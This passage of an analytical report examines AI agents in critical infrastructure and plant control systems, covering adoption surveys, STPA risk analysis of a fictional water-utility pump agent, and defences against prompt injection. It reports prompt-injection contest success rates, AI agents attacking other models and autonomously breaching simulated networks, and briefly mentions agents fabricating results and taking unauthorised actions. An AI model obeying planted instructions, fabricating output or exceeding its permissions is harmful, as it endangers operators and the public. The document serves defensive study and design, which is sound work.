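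Many of these agents probably only read network traffic and warn an analyst. Threat detection was the most common use of AI in the survey, at 33.8%. But 22.2% used AI for incident response and triage, and the published figures don't separate tools that suggest a response from tools that carry one out. An agent with permission to disconnect a suspicious device could stop a pump by mistake.

Operators also need to be able to manage without the AI. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely on it can lose the skills to run equipment manually, and the SANS results suggest those skills are already in doubt. Every security leader who answered expected their plant to keep running through a full compromise of its IT systems, and 62% would fall back temporarily on manual controls. But only 15% of the practitioners said critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and another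 40% did not know.

Staffing makes checking agents harder. Zorz reports that 68% of practitioners thought losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk. Such an organisation might understandably want an agent to fill the gap, but those veterans are probably also the people best able to notice when the agent is wrong.

Some AI systems may already be able to change settings in a plant. SANS's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) announced a presentation of separate survey results with the security company OPSWAT. The presentation's topics included the risk from cloud-connected AI with "write-back access to control systems", which lets the AI send values or commands to the equipment. The announcement hints that such systems exist, but it contains no figures to show how common they are.

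### The survey behind the 82% figure

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes good practice in cloud security, reports that 82% of enterprises have AI agents they did not know about (*82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*, 2026). It collected 418 responses online from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

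The headline differs slightly from the finding. In the survey, 82% of respondents reported discovering a previously unknown agent at some point in the past year, and 41% had done so several times. This would include an organisation that found one agent and removed it a month later, but no survey can count agents that nobody has found. "Agent" also had a broad meaning, since respondents found them in places such as scripting environments and LLM platforms with custom assistants and plugins.

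An invitation that appears to belong to this survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action*, offered volunteers a chance to win gift cards or earphones. According to the invitation, about 29 questions would take five minutes, or roughly ten seconds each, which is too little time to check an inventory. People who had recently had trouble with an agent may also have been more likely to take part.

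Even if the true share were half as large, unofficial agents would still be common in offices. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) also suggests that controls are weakest at the end of an agent's life. While 68% of organisations reviewed agents' permissions, only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and an agent that nobody retires may keep its credentials. When an agent went beyond its scope, 38% of respondents required a person to approve the action, 24% required a log entry, and 11% blocked it automatically.

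None of this shows what happens in control rooms. The published results do not separate utilities from banks or retailers, and the respondents worked in IT and security, so some may never have seen an OT network. Control room engineers also usually change software rarely and under formal procedures, which makes it harder to start an agent on a whim. Unofficial agents are therefore probably rarer there, but given the poor visibility SANS found, any that exist could go unnoticed for longer.

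The office figure still matters to a utility because its office network may lead to the plant. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an analysis by the security company Forescout, which found that OT devices often share a network segment with ordinary business equipment. An unofficial agent on an office computer could therefore already have a route to a controller, and a capable one might find a way in. In an isolated laboratory at the consultancy Booz Allen, attacking AI models got from a breached outer network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*).

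### Incidents caused by an operator's own agent

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year. According to The Paypers, 61% of the organisations that had an incident suffered data exposure (about 40% of the whole sample), and 43% suffered operational disruption (about 28% of the whole sample).

Every respondent who reported an incident said it had materially harmed the business. This is odd, because near misses are common in IT. Respondents may have counted only damaging events as incidents, or the questionnaire may have had no suitable option for harmless ones.

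The percentages also don't show what went wrong in any particular case. A useful record would describe separately the model's error, the agent's access, and the review that should have caught the problem, because each needs a different fix.

Two invented scenarios from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners show the difference. In one, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation connects an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, uses the old permissions to reach account-management functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on every request would have helped, but a better model might not have, because the attack can work without the model making any mistake.

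In the other scenario, a group of agents keeps replanning and passing vague tasks around until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then make up results, which others accept as true. Here the models do make errors, which spread because nothing validates their output. If an operator recorded both cases as "AI agent failure", other operators would learn very little about what went wrong in each.

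Neither the Takepoint figures nor the reported SANS results link any physical harm in OT to an operator's own agent, though they can't rule out that an agent has caused harm. The share of SANS respondents who said an incident had affected safety rose from 8% to 13%. But the most common types of incident were ransomware and the compromise of credentials shared between IT and OT, and Muncaster's account does not mention agents as a cause.

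The limited use of agents would explain much of this lack of reported accidents. If one respondent in twenty has an agent in production, and the agent is mostly used to watch for intruders, physical accidents should be rare even if agents are fairly unreliable.

Weak reporting could also hide some cases. SANS respondents detected only 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the two previous years. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, funded by the security company Aembit, more than two-thirds of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. If an agent working under an engineer's account sent a wrong setting to a pump, the log would show the engineer's name, and the company might well blame human error. A survey of cyber incidents might miss the fault because there was no attack. Companies also have commercial reasons not to disclose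 mistakes they are not required to report.

Weak reporting is a good explanation for the lack of records of minor incidents. It is less convincing for major accidents, because a blackout or a death is much harder to hide than a wrong setting, although investigators could still overlook an agent's part in it.

### Whether agents "increasingly operate" in infrastructure

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners said that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors", but gave no figures. The number of agents that Pentagon staff have built supports this well for defence, at least in offices. Takepoint's survey is reasonable evidence that some infrastructure operators use agents.

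Takepoint's published figures cover a single moment, so any claim that agent use is increasing is an inference. Growth seems likely, because there were about three pilots for every agent in production. But companies sometimes abandon pilots, and about 40% of the 1,000 industrial professionals in a Cisco survey called cybersecurity a major obstacle to adopting AI, according to Digital Watch's *Cisco report highlights cybersecurity risks and benefits of industrial AI*. The claim that operators use agents across sectors is also doubtful, because Takepoint's press release gives no breakdown by sector. Most of the agents could be in factories, with hardly any in water or rail.

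The agencies added that agents support "mission-critical capabilities". If HyperQ is an agent, it arguably does so, because PJM expects demand to grow by up to 70 gigawatts by 2038 and needs new plants to connect in time. But if the tool failed, it would probably delay a power station rather than cause an immediate blackout.

An annual count of operators' agents would settle most of this. It would need to sample operators at random within each sector, since volunteers may not be typical. Each operator would list its agents, the Purdue levels they can reach, whether they read, advise or act, and who approves their actions. Incident surveys such as the SANS survey could add a question on whether an agent was involved and what access it had. To answer, operators would need a complete inventory of their agents, and if the Cloud Security Alliance's figures are roughly right, many organisations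 do not have one even for the agents in their own offices.

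## Deciding which tasks an agent may be given

An organisation that follows the allied advice to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks must first work out which tasks qualify. One way is to start from a need, list every action an agent could take to address it, and rate each by the harm it might cause. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) adds a search for harm caused by interactions between parts that each work properly.

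The example from here on is a fictional water utility. Its six pumps fill two tanks, and the water level in each tank must stay between 2.0 and 4.5 metres. If a level drops too low, customers may lose pressure, and if it rises too high, the tank may overflow. At present, simple controllers start and stop the pumps at fixed levels. The utility is considering an LLM-based agent that would read tank levels, electricity prices, demand forecasts and maintenance notes, and propose a new pump schedule every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. A duty operator would decide whether to use each proposal.

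### The need and the alternatives

The utility should first write down what it needs without mentioning AI. "Pumping uses too much electricity when prices are high" is a need, and a timer might meet it. CISA and its partners tell operators to check whether an established technology would meet the need before they consider a newer and more complex one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that dropping a low-value process, such as a daily pumping report that nobody reads, may be safer than giving it to an agent.

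The pump agent might well fail this comparison. Six pumps that are either on or off have only 64 combinations in any 15-minute period, and ordinary optimisation software can plan a whole day from forecast demand and prices. The agent has an advantage only when information arrives as text, such as an email from a contractor saying pump 4 will be out of service until Thursday. The best design is probably an LLM that reads such messages and passes the numbers to an optimiser. But if these emails come only twice a month, an employee could type in the changes and the utility would not need an agent.

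Suppose the emails come daily and the agent still looks worthwhile. According to DIGIT, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends that organisations then determine how much autonomy the agent needs, because some agents only have to make suggestions. The utility's agent is one of these.

The need also has to be translated into thresholds that the system can fail to meet. CISA and its partners give the fictional example of assessing AI for maintaining an industrial generator. The system should detect potential failures 30 days in advance. To count as a success, it must cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and improve overall equipment effectiveness, a standard measure of productivity, by 10%. Data collection must not push network use above 80% of bandwidth, and false alarms must be rare and come with enough context for operators to act on.

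Most of this is measurable, so a manager could use it to cancel a disappointing project. But the percentages have no baseline or time period, and "rare" is not quantified. The assessment also lists only one risk, that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be much worse, especially if the maintenance team has cut back on inspections because it trusts the forecasts.

A threshold for false alarms is easy to get wrong. Suppose a generator has a 1% chance of failing in any 30-day period, and the system detects 90% of failures but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the periods without a failure. Over 1,000 periods it would raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so roughly five in six alarms would be wrong. A better threshold would require, say, at least half of all alarms to be correct. CISA and its partners similarly advise elsewhere in their text comparing false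 positives with the base rate of true ones.

The water utility might ask for an 8% cut in electricity costs compared with the same months of the previous year. It might also accept no more than one proposal in 1,000 that would take a tank outside its limits. At 96 proposals a day, even that rate allows a dangerous proposal about every ten days.

### Listing and rating the actions

The next step is to list every action the agent's tools and credentials would allow, including those nobody intends it to take. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise classifying these actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They give no scale or formula, so the utility has to make its own judgements. Here is one plausible classification.

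| Action | Impact of a mistake | Likelihood of a mistake | Reversibility | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read tank levels and prices | Low | Low | Nothing to undo | Allowed |
| Propose a schedule | Low until somebody uses it | Medium | The operator can discard it | Allowed |
| Put a schedule into effect | High | Medium | Usually reversible if somebody notices in time | Needs approval |
| Book a pump repair with a contractor | Medium | Low | Reversible until the crew starts work | Needs approval |
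| Change the 2.0 or 4.5 metre limit | High | Low | Easy to reset, but a tank may overflow first | Forbidden |
| Switch off a tank alarm | High | Low | Easy to reset, but staff may miss an emergency first | Forbidden |
| Delete logs | High | Low | Permanent without a backup | Forbidden |

Whether a mistake can be reversed depends on how much time there is to correct it. Suppose a tank's level falls by 0.5 metres an hour when its pumps are off. At 3.0 metres, the operator has two hours to correct a bad schedule. At 2.1 metres, the operator has only 12 minutes, which is less than the time between two proposals. The utility could therefore forbid the agent from proposing to switch off a tank's pumps when the level is below, say, 2.5 metres.

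The utility would do better to decide which actions to forbid by their impact and reversibility, and to use likelihood only to sort the rest. If it instead scored each factor from one to five and multiplied the scores, a disaster with an impact of five and a likelihood of one would get the same score as a typing error with an impact of one and a likelihood of five. Likelihood is also the hardest factor to estimate, because methods for evaluating agents are immature and an attacker can use prompt injection to deliberately cause a mistake that would otherwise be rare.

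The NCSC has a longer list of factors for judging the risk of automated cyber defence: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Reach is a useful addition because a bad pump schedule affects two tanks, while a bad firewall rule could cut off every computer in the company.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. They also want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from taking on riskier work by itself. An agent that rated the risk of its own actions might classify a dangerous one as routine, particularly if an attacker had written some of the text it was reading.

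### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Rating actions one at a time misses failures to act and conflicts between actions that are each reasonable alone. The same agencies say that analysing components separately is not enough for agents, and recommend STPA, a method that Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed. STPA treats safety as a problem of control and has four steps.

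Analysts begin by defining the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the utility, the losses are customers going without safe water and flooding damaging property. The hazards are a tank level below 2.0 metres or above 4.5 metres.

They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The agent proposes schedules to the operator, who sends the approved ones to the controllers that run the pumps. Sensors measure the tank levels, and a data link carries the readings to the agent.

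The third step is to go through each command in the diagram and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA provides four prompts.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example at the utility |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the system needs it | The schedule leaves all pumps off while a tank is draining |
| Somebody gives it when it causes a hazard | The schedule starts a pump when the tank is nearly full |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator approves a schedule after demand has changed |
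| It stops too soon or lasts too long | No new proposal arrives, so a pump keeps running on the old one |

Finally, analysts ask how each unsafe command could come about, including when nothing is broken. CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the OT network, so that the AI system does not become a permanent way in. Suppose the utility follows this advice and sends the agent new tank readings every 30 minutes. One tank is filling at 0.6 metres an hour. The agent receives a reading of 4.1 metres, treats it as current, and calculates that another 15 minutes of pumping will bring the level to a safe 4.25 metres. But the reading is almost 30 minutes old, and the true level is already about 4.4 metres. The operator checks the forecast, finds it within the limit and approves the pumping, which brings the level to 4.55 metres.

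In this case, the sensor was accurate, the data link sent data at its set times, the arithmetic was right and the controller ran the approved schedule. Each part would have passed its own tests, because the fault lies in an assumption about the age of the data. The analysis leads to two requirements: the agent must reject readings older than a set age, and the old level controllers must stay in place with the power to override any schedule. The analysis also helps with less obvious cases. For instance, if the operator rejects a proposal and nobody tells the agent, the agent may plan its next schedule around a pump that isn't running.

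The agencies also recommend a security extension, STPA-Sec, which considers how an attacker could cause the same unsafe commands. At the utility, an attacker could send a false maintenance note reporting that three pumps had failed.

STPA takes skilled people a lot of time, and because it does not produce probabilities, it gives little help in deciding which scenarios to fix first. Its diagram can also go out of date quickly if an agent can start other agents or pick up new tools. The agencies cite no trial comparing STPA with other methods on LLM agents. There are still good reasons to use it, because many of the risks the agencies describe come from the links between parts of a system.

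### The case for adopting agents quickly

This analysis takes time, and some officials think delay is the greater danger. The Department of War (2026) argues in its AI strategy, a memorandum of 9 January, that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so "speed wins". An armed force learns what a new tool is good for mainly by using it, and one that starts late has less time to learn before it needs the tool in a war. The Department's central judgement is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI does not reliably do what its users intend.

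The strategy orders the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute, and the memorandum counts testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers". The allied low-risk rule is voluntary guidance, so the board could presumably waive an internal rule based on it. Frequent updates also make it harder to rate actions, since a new model may make different mistakes from the old one.

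It is reasonable to count delay as a risk, and cautious organisations often forget to. But the memorandum does not estimate either risk, and it applies the same judgement to very different tasks. Its projects range from office software to agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A late after-action report does much less harm than a late warning of an attack, and an error in the report usually does less harm than an error in targeting.

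Infrastructure operators have their own reason to hurry because attackers are using AI too. In a joint statement published in June 2026, the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned that AI was lowering barriers for attackers and shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation (NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*). In July the UK's NCSC wrote that activities which once took attackers weeks can now take minutes (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*). Utilities are especially exposed because, as BCS's *Securing the age of AI* notes, many industrial control systems were designed without security in mind. By November the NCSC was warning of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two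 years (NCSC's *Cyber chief*).

The strongest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in every completed run and without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Zero Energy had stronger security than the company network, and AISI had not planted a way in.

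Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. By comparison, the industrial organisations in the SANS survey took more than a day to detect most incidents.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Zero Energy is also a simulated company network, so the result doesn't show that the models could have gone on to operate a water plant. The lack of a security team seems the most important of these conditions, because defenders might stop a noisy attack that would otherwise succeed.

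The disabled safeguards offer limited reassurance, because anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards. In AISI's 2025 cyber tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models, and the gap had narrowed by a later evaluation. AISI cautioned that open models might not match the most recent jumps in ability. Even so, a utility that plans several years ahead should probably assume that criminals will have a model similar to GPT-6.2 Astra within that time.

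### The case for restraint

This does not mean defenders should hand their networks to agents. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

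Martin argues that automated tools are good at attacking because an exploit either works or fails, which gives the agent clear feedback. A defender's agent often lacks that feedback, since a quiet network may be secure or may have an undetected intruder. Defenders also work on live systems, where a faulty patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption they wanted to prevent. Somebody therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon observed that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that took down the same systems.

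Simple arithmetic supports Chismon. If an attacker's agent makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, it has a 99% chance of getting in at least once, and the failures do the attacker very little harm. If a defender's agent makes 100 changes, each with a 1% chance of causing an outage, there is a 63% chance of at least one outage. Most boards would not accept that risk, even though the defender's agent is right far more often than the attacker's.

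Martin also reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the June warning, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. When AI models from several companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer, most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, a problem an organisation can deal with without buying an agent. The Five Eyes leaders asked organisations to put basic security practices first and give their security chiefs more authority. They called AI a powerful tool for defence, but did not include adopting agents among their four main requests.

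Chismon's argument is weaker for some defensive work. An agent that attacks a copy of the utility's own network gets the same clear signal as a criminal's agent, and a failed attempt harms nobody. A guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI notes that defenders adopted earlier hacking tools, such as Metasploit, for their own security tests, and predicts that the same will happen with AI after a risky period. The NCSC is itself building Cyber Shield, a programme of agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon accepts that nobody has yet made autonomous defensive actions safe enough, and suggests starting with tasks such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts.

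### Whether the low-risk rule is workable

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different tasks. The threat of faster attacks is a good reason to use agents to look for flaws, prepare patches and sort alerts. It does not justify using one to schedule pumps, which would save electricity but would not make the utility harder to attack, and might give intruders another way in. Chismon's warning applies mainly to changes on live systems, so it is little reason to avoid agents that only read and advise.

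They do conflict over automatic responses to an attack in progress. If an intruder can take over a network in five hours, waiting until morning for a manager's approval could be disastrous, but so could an agent disconnecting the control room by mistake. Under the action ratings, blocking one office laptop for 30 minutes is easy to reverse and affects one person, so the utility could allow it in advance. Cutting the link to the pump controllers should still need approval from a person on call.

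The low-risk rule is much more practical for a water utility, a hospital or an army if it applies to each task, because such organisations also have invoices to process and meetings to arrange. It looks unworkable if it applies to their work as a whole. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes a similar test from the NCSC, which says benefits are likely where tasks are "repetitive, well-understood and low risk".

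A harder problem is whether to judge a task's risk before or after adding safeguards. The allied guide is inconsistent on this, because it limits agents to low-risk tasks but also recommends human approval for "high stakes actions", which would be unnecessary if agents never took part in them. Organisations can argue that almost any task is low risk if they count every safeguard, but if they count none, the utility must reject its pump agent even though the agent only makes proposals.

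A sensible compromise is to count only safeguards that would still work if the model were wrong and the person checking it were tired. The level controllers qualify if they are independent of the agent and can override its schedules. A bad proposal should then mostly waste electricity, which arguably makes the task low-risk. The utility should reject the agent if it lacks such controllers, because the main protection against a flood would be 96 human decisions a day.

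Requiring tasks to be "non-sensitive" causes more problems than requiring them to be "low-risk". An agent that looks for weaknesses in a utility's network needs network diagrams and equipment lists, which CISA and its partners class among the data most valuable to attackers. Taken literally, the requirement would forbid this use, which is one of those most clearly justified by the threat of AI-enabled attacks. An operator could reasonably make an exception for an agent that runs on its own premises, works on a copy of the network and cannot send anything out.

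An exception is much harder to justify for agents that suggest targets to commanders. A strike is irreversible, and the main check on a bad suggestion is the judgement of a commander who may have only seconds or minutes to consider it. On any normal reading, the rule excludes this work. The Department of War is going ahead with it anyway, so the people building these agents will need the guide's more detailed advice about access, testing and approval.

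## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

An agent's designers should assume that an attacker will sometimes steer it, because a language model cannot reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from text that someone else has planted. Training and filters make a successful attack less likely, but the damage from one depends mostly on things outside the model, such as the agent's credentials, its network routes and the ordinary programs that check its requests. At the fictional water utility, one such program can reject a schedule that would overfill a tank, whatever led the agent to propose it. The program won't catch every faulty sensor or stop the agent from wasting electricity.

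### Why a model confuses instructions with data

An LLM writes by repeatedly predicting the next token from all the text so far, which can include both the operator's standing instructions and a stranger's email. The model has no built-in distinction between the two, as David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). In his example, a recruitment system asks a model to score CVs. An applicant can hide an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model may follow it.

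The fix for SQL injection does not work against prompt injection, because it relies on the strict grammar of a database language, which English lacks. An agent also often has to act on what it reads. If a contractor writes to the water utility, "please leave pump 4 off until Thursday", the sentence is both information and a request. A useful agent should probably comply, but an attacker could send exactly the same sentence.

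David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but in his view they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit an LLM. He worries that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them.

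### How well models resist prompt injection

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on who is attacking and how many tries they get. In a contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Attackers who wanted confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time when they hid their text in material the agent would read, compared with 7.8% when they addressed the agent directly. Both rates are well above the overall 3%, so they must cover a narrower set of attempts.

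*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered office tools, coding and the use of a computer screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of those against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which are now old models.

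Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, since contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But a real attacker can keep trying, and attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for that model on coding tasks, where the success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time, so some tasks were probably much harder to attack than others. Even so, 63% is far too high for an agent with access to anything important.

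Newer models are better at resisting attacks by people. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the same contest platform succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind team then used AI agents as the attackers. In each of 100 scenarios, agents running on Gemini 4 Argon had up to 320 tries to get another model to make a tool call unrelated to its user's request.

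| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 tries | Scenarios resisted after all tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |

When three weaker Gemini models attacked it, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for 150 tries. An operator's agent can therefore become easier to hijack when attackers get a better model, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

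Google had switched off the defences that normally surround its models, so the results describe the models alone. The target actions were also mostly harmless, and a model might have refused something plainly malicious. A water utility could not rely on such refusals, because a damaging command such as "switch off pump 3" can look harmless too. The open-weight results are a particular problem for infrastructure because an operator that wants to keep plant data on its own premises will often have to run an open-weight model. Each of the three tested resisted in only one scenario out of 100.

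### Filters, training and designs that restrict actions

A filter scans incoming text for signs of an attack, while training teaches the model to give priority to its operator's instructions. Both can reduce successful attacks. But an attacker can easily get round a filter that blocks known phrases by rewording the command, and a second model that screens the text is open to prompt injection itself. Narisetty and colleagues cite a 2025 study of twelve published defences, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. Researchers who adapted their attacks to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

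The alternative is to assume that some planted text will fool the model, and to restrict what can happen next. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, does this with two models and an ordinary program. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to email the minutes of a meeting to everyone who attended. The first model sees only this request and writes a plan to open the minutes, find the addresses and send the file. The second model reads the minutes and picks out the addresses, but has no tools. If an attacker has added "delete the calendar" to the minutes, the instruction has no effect because the plan has no such step. The attacker could still add a false address, so the program that carries out the plan tracks where each value came from and who may receive the file, and blocks any email that breaks the rules.

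Progent, another design, leaves the agent as it is and checks each tool call against written rules. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on a standard set of tasks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues, of the company LaunchSafe, ran their own test with a small open-weight model, and the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote with the defence in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They describe their result as a single small data point, from a weak model and one attack template. They also warn that researchers have mostly tested such designs against fixed lists of attacks, the same method that made the twelve broken defences look strong.

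These designs should still hold up better than filters, because a program that compares a tool call with a fixed list gives the same answer however cleverly an attacker words an email. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow, which may be easy if the rules are loose. David C passes on a simple way to tighten them, which is to reduce a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is reading. An agent that reads emails from the public should then have no tool that the operator would refuse to give the public.

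These designs make agents somewhat less useful. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens, according to figures from Narisetty and colleagues. An agent that must set its plan in advance would also struggle with a request such as "do whatever this email asks". That could be a serious loss for an office assistant, but the pump agent would lose very little because it does the same job 96 times a day.

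Restricting an agent's actions offers much less protection when its output is advice. If planted text leads an intelligence-analysis agent to rank a target too highly, there is no forbidden tool call to block, because ranking targets is the agent's intended task. Military users would have to rely more on controlling which sources the agent reads and on checking its claims against other evidence.

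### Identity, permissions and network access

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend access controls that work the same way whichever model the agent uses. The first is a separate identity for each agent, in the form of a cryptographic key or certificate. A service admits an agent only if the agent is in a register of approved agents and can prove that it holds its key. If several agents shared one account, an operator could not shut out a compromised one without stopping them all. In OT, CISA and its partners want logs to show an AI system's identity separately from any person's or machine's, so that a company does not blame an engineer for an agent's mistake.

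Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief. Someone who copies a key that lasts a year may have months to use it, but a token that lasts 15 minutes will probably expire before the thief finds out what it gives access to. Short lifetimes don't help if the attacker controls the agent, because the agent will keep obtaining new tokens.

Checking authorisation at every request stops an attacker from using out-of-date permissions, as the attacker does in the agencies' ticket-sorting scenario. The check should cover the person behind a request as well as the agent. A check on the agent alone would still let the insider in the patching scenario delete the firewall logs.

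Attackers can publish malicious tools under names very close to those of real ones, and agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. Restricting an agent to an approved list of tools, with exact versions, prevents it from using these imitations, as long as it cannot edit the list or its own permissions.

The agencies also suggest splitting work between roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The reader handles outside text but cannot act, and the actuator can act but does not see that text. Planted instructions can still reach the actuator if the reader passes on free text, so it is safer for the reader to fill in a form with fixed fields, such as a pump number and two dates.

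Network segmentation divides a network into zones and controls the traffic between them, so that an intruder who takes over one agent cannot easily move on to the next. In August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice to block an agent's connections by default where possible and allow only those it needs. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that this followed several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. The NCSC warned that agents may find weaknesses in the barriers around them, and told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model.

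Agents should also have no write access to logs. The services that receive an agent's requests can record them and send the records to a separate store. Then neither a malfunctioning agent nor an attacker who controls it can use the agent's access to remove the evidence.

Most of these controls are familiar from ordinary IT, so a large organisation may already have the tools to apply them. But GenAI.mil has 103,000 agents, too many for anyone to set up keys, rules and tool lists by hand. The platform would have to apply strict defaults to each new agent automatically, and somebody would have to check that it had done so.

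### Data flows and fixed limits in OT

In a plant, the safest arrangement is for data to flow outwards only. The plant sends a copy of its readings to a server elsewhere, and the agent works from the copy. A data diode, whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction, can enforce this. An attacker who takes over the agent then cannot reach the controllers through that link. CISA and its partners also advise against persistent inbound access, meaning connections into the plant that stay open even when nobody needs them.

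An agent that only forecasts repairs can stay behind a data diode permanently, but one that proposes settings needs a way to send them back to the plant. An operator can type in the settings, or the plant can fetch a small file from a staging server between its network and the agent's. Fetching a file is quicker but opens a narrow inbound path, so the plant should accept only a very simple file and discard anything it does not recognise.

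Conventional controllers should enforce the physical limits, whatever the agent outputs. They run fixed logic, do not process untrusted text such as emails, and respond quickly enough for the process. CISA and its partners also want a plant to be able to fall back on traditional automation or manual control when the AI fails. Safety systems, which shut equipment down in dangerous conditions, need to be separate from both the agent and these controllers. If the agent could change both a pump's setting and the alarm that detects a bad setting, one error could create a bad setting and stop the alarm from detecting it.

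Much of this overlaps with zero trust, the principle that no person or device should be trusted just for being inside a network, so every access needs its own check. CISA wrote *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State. It covers OT in general rather than AI. CISA (2026) announced it on 29 April, the day before the NSA announced the allied guide on agents, and warned that hackers such as the Volt Typhoon group had targeted OT systems.

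In the new guide, the agencies write that blanket use of IT methods in OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Controllers can stay in service for decades, and most OT networks run without authentication or encryption. Many old controllers execute any well-formed command they receive and cannot check an agent's certificate or reject an expired token. A routine security scan can knock an old device offline. Patches may have to wait for a maintenance shutdown, and there may be few logs of what happened in the meantime.

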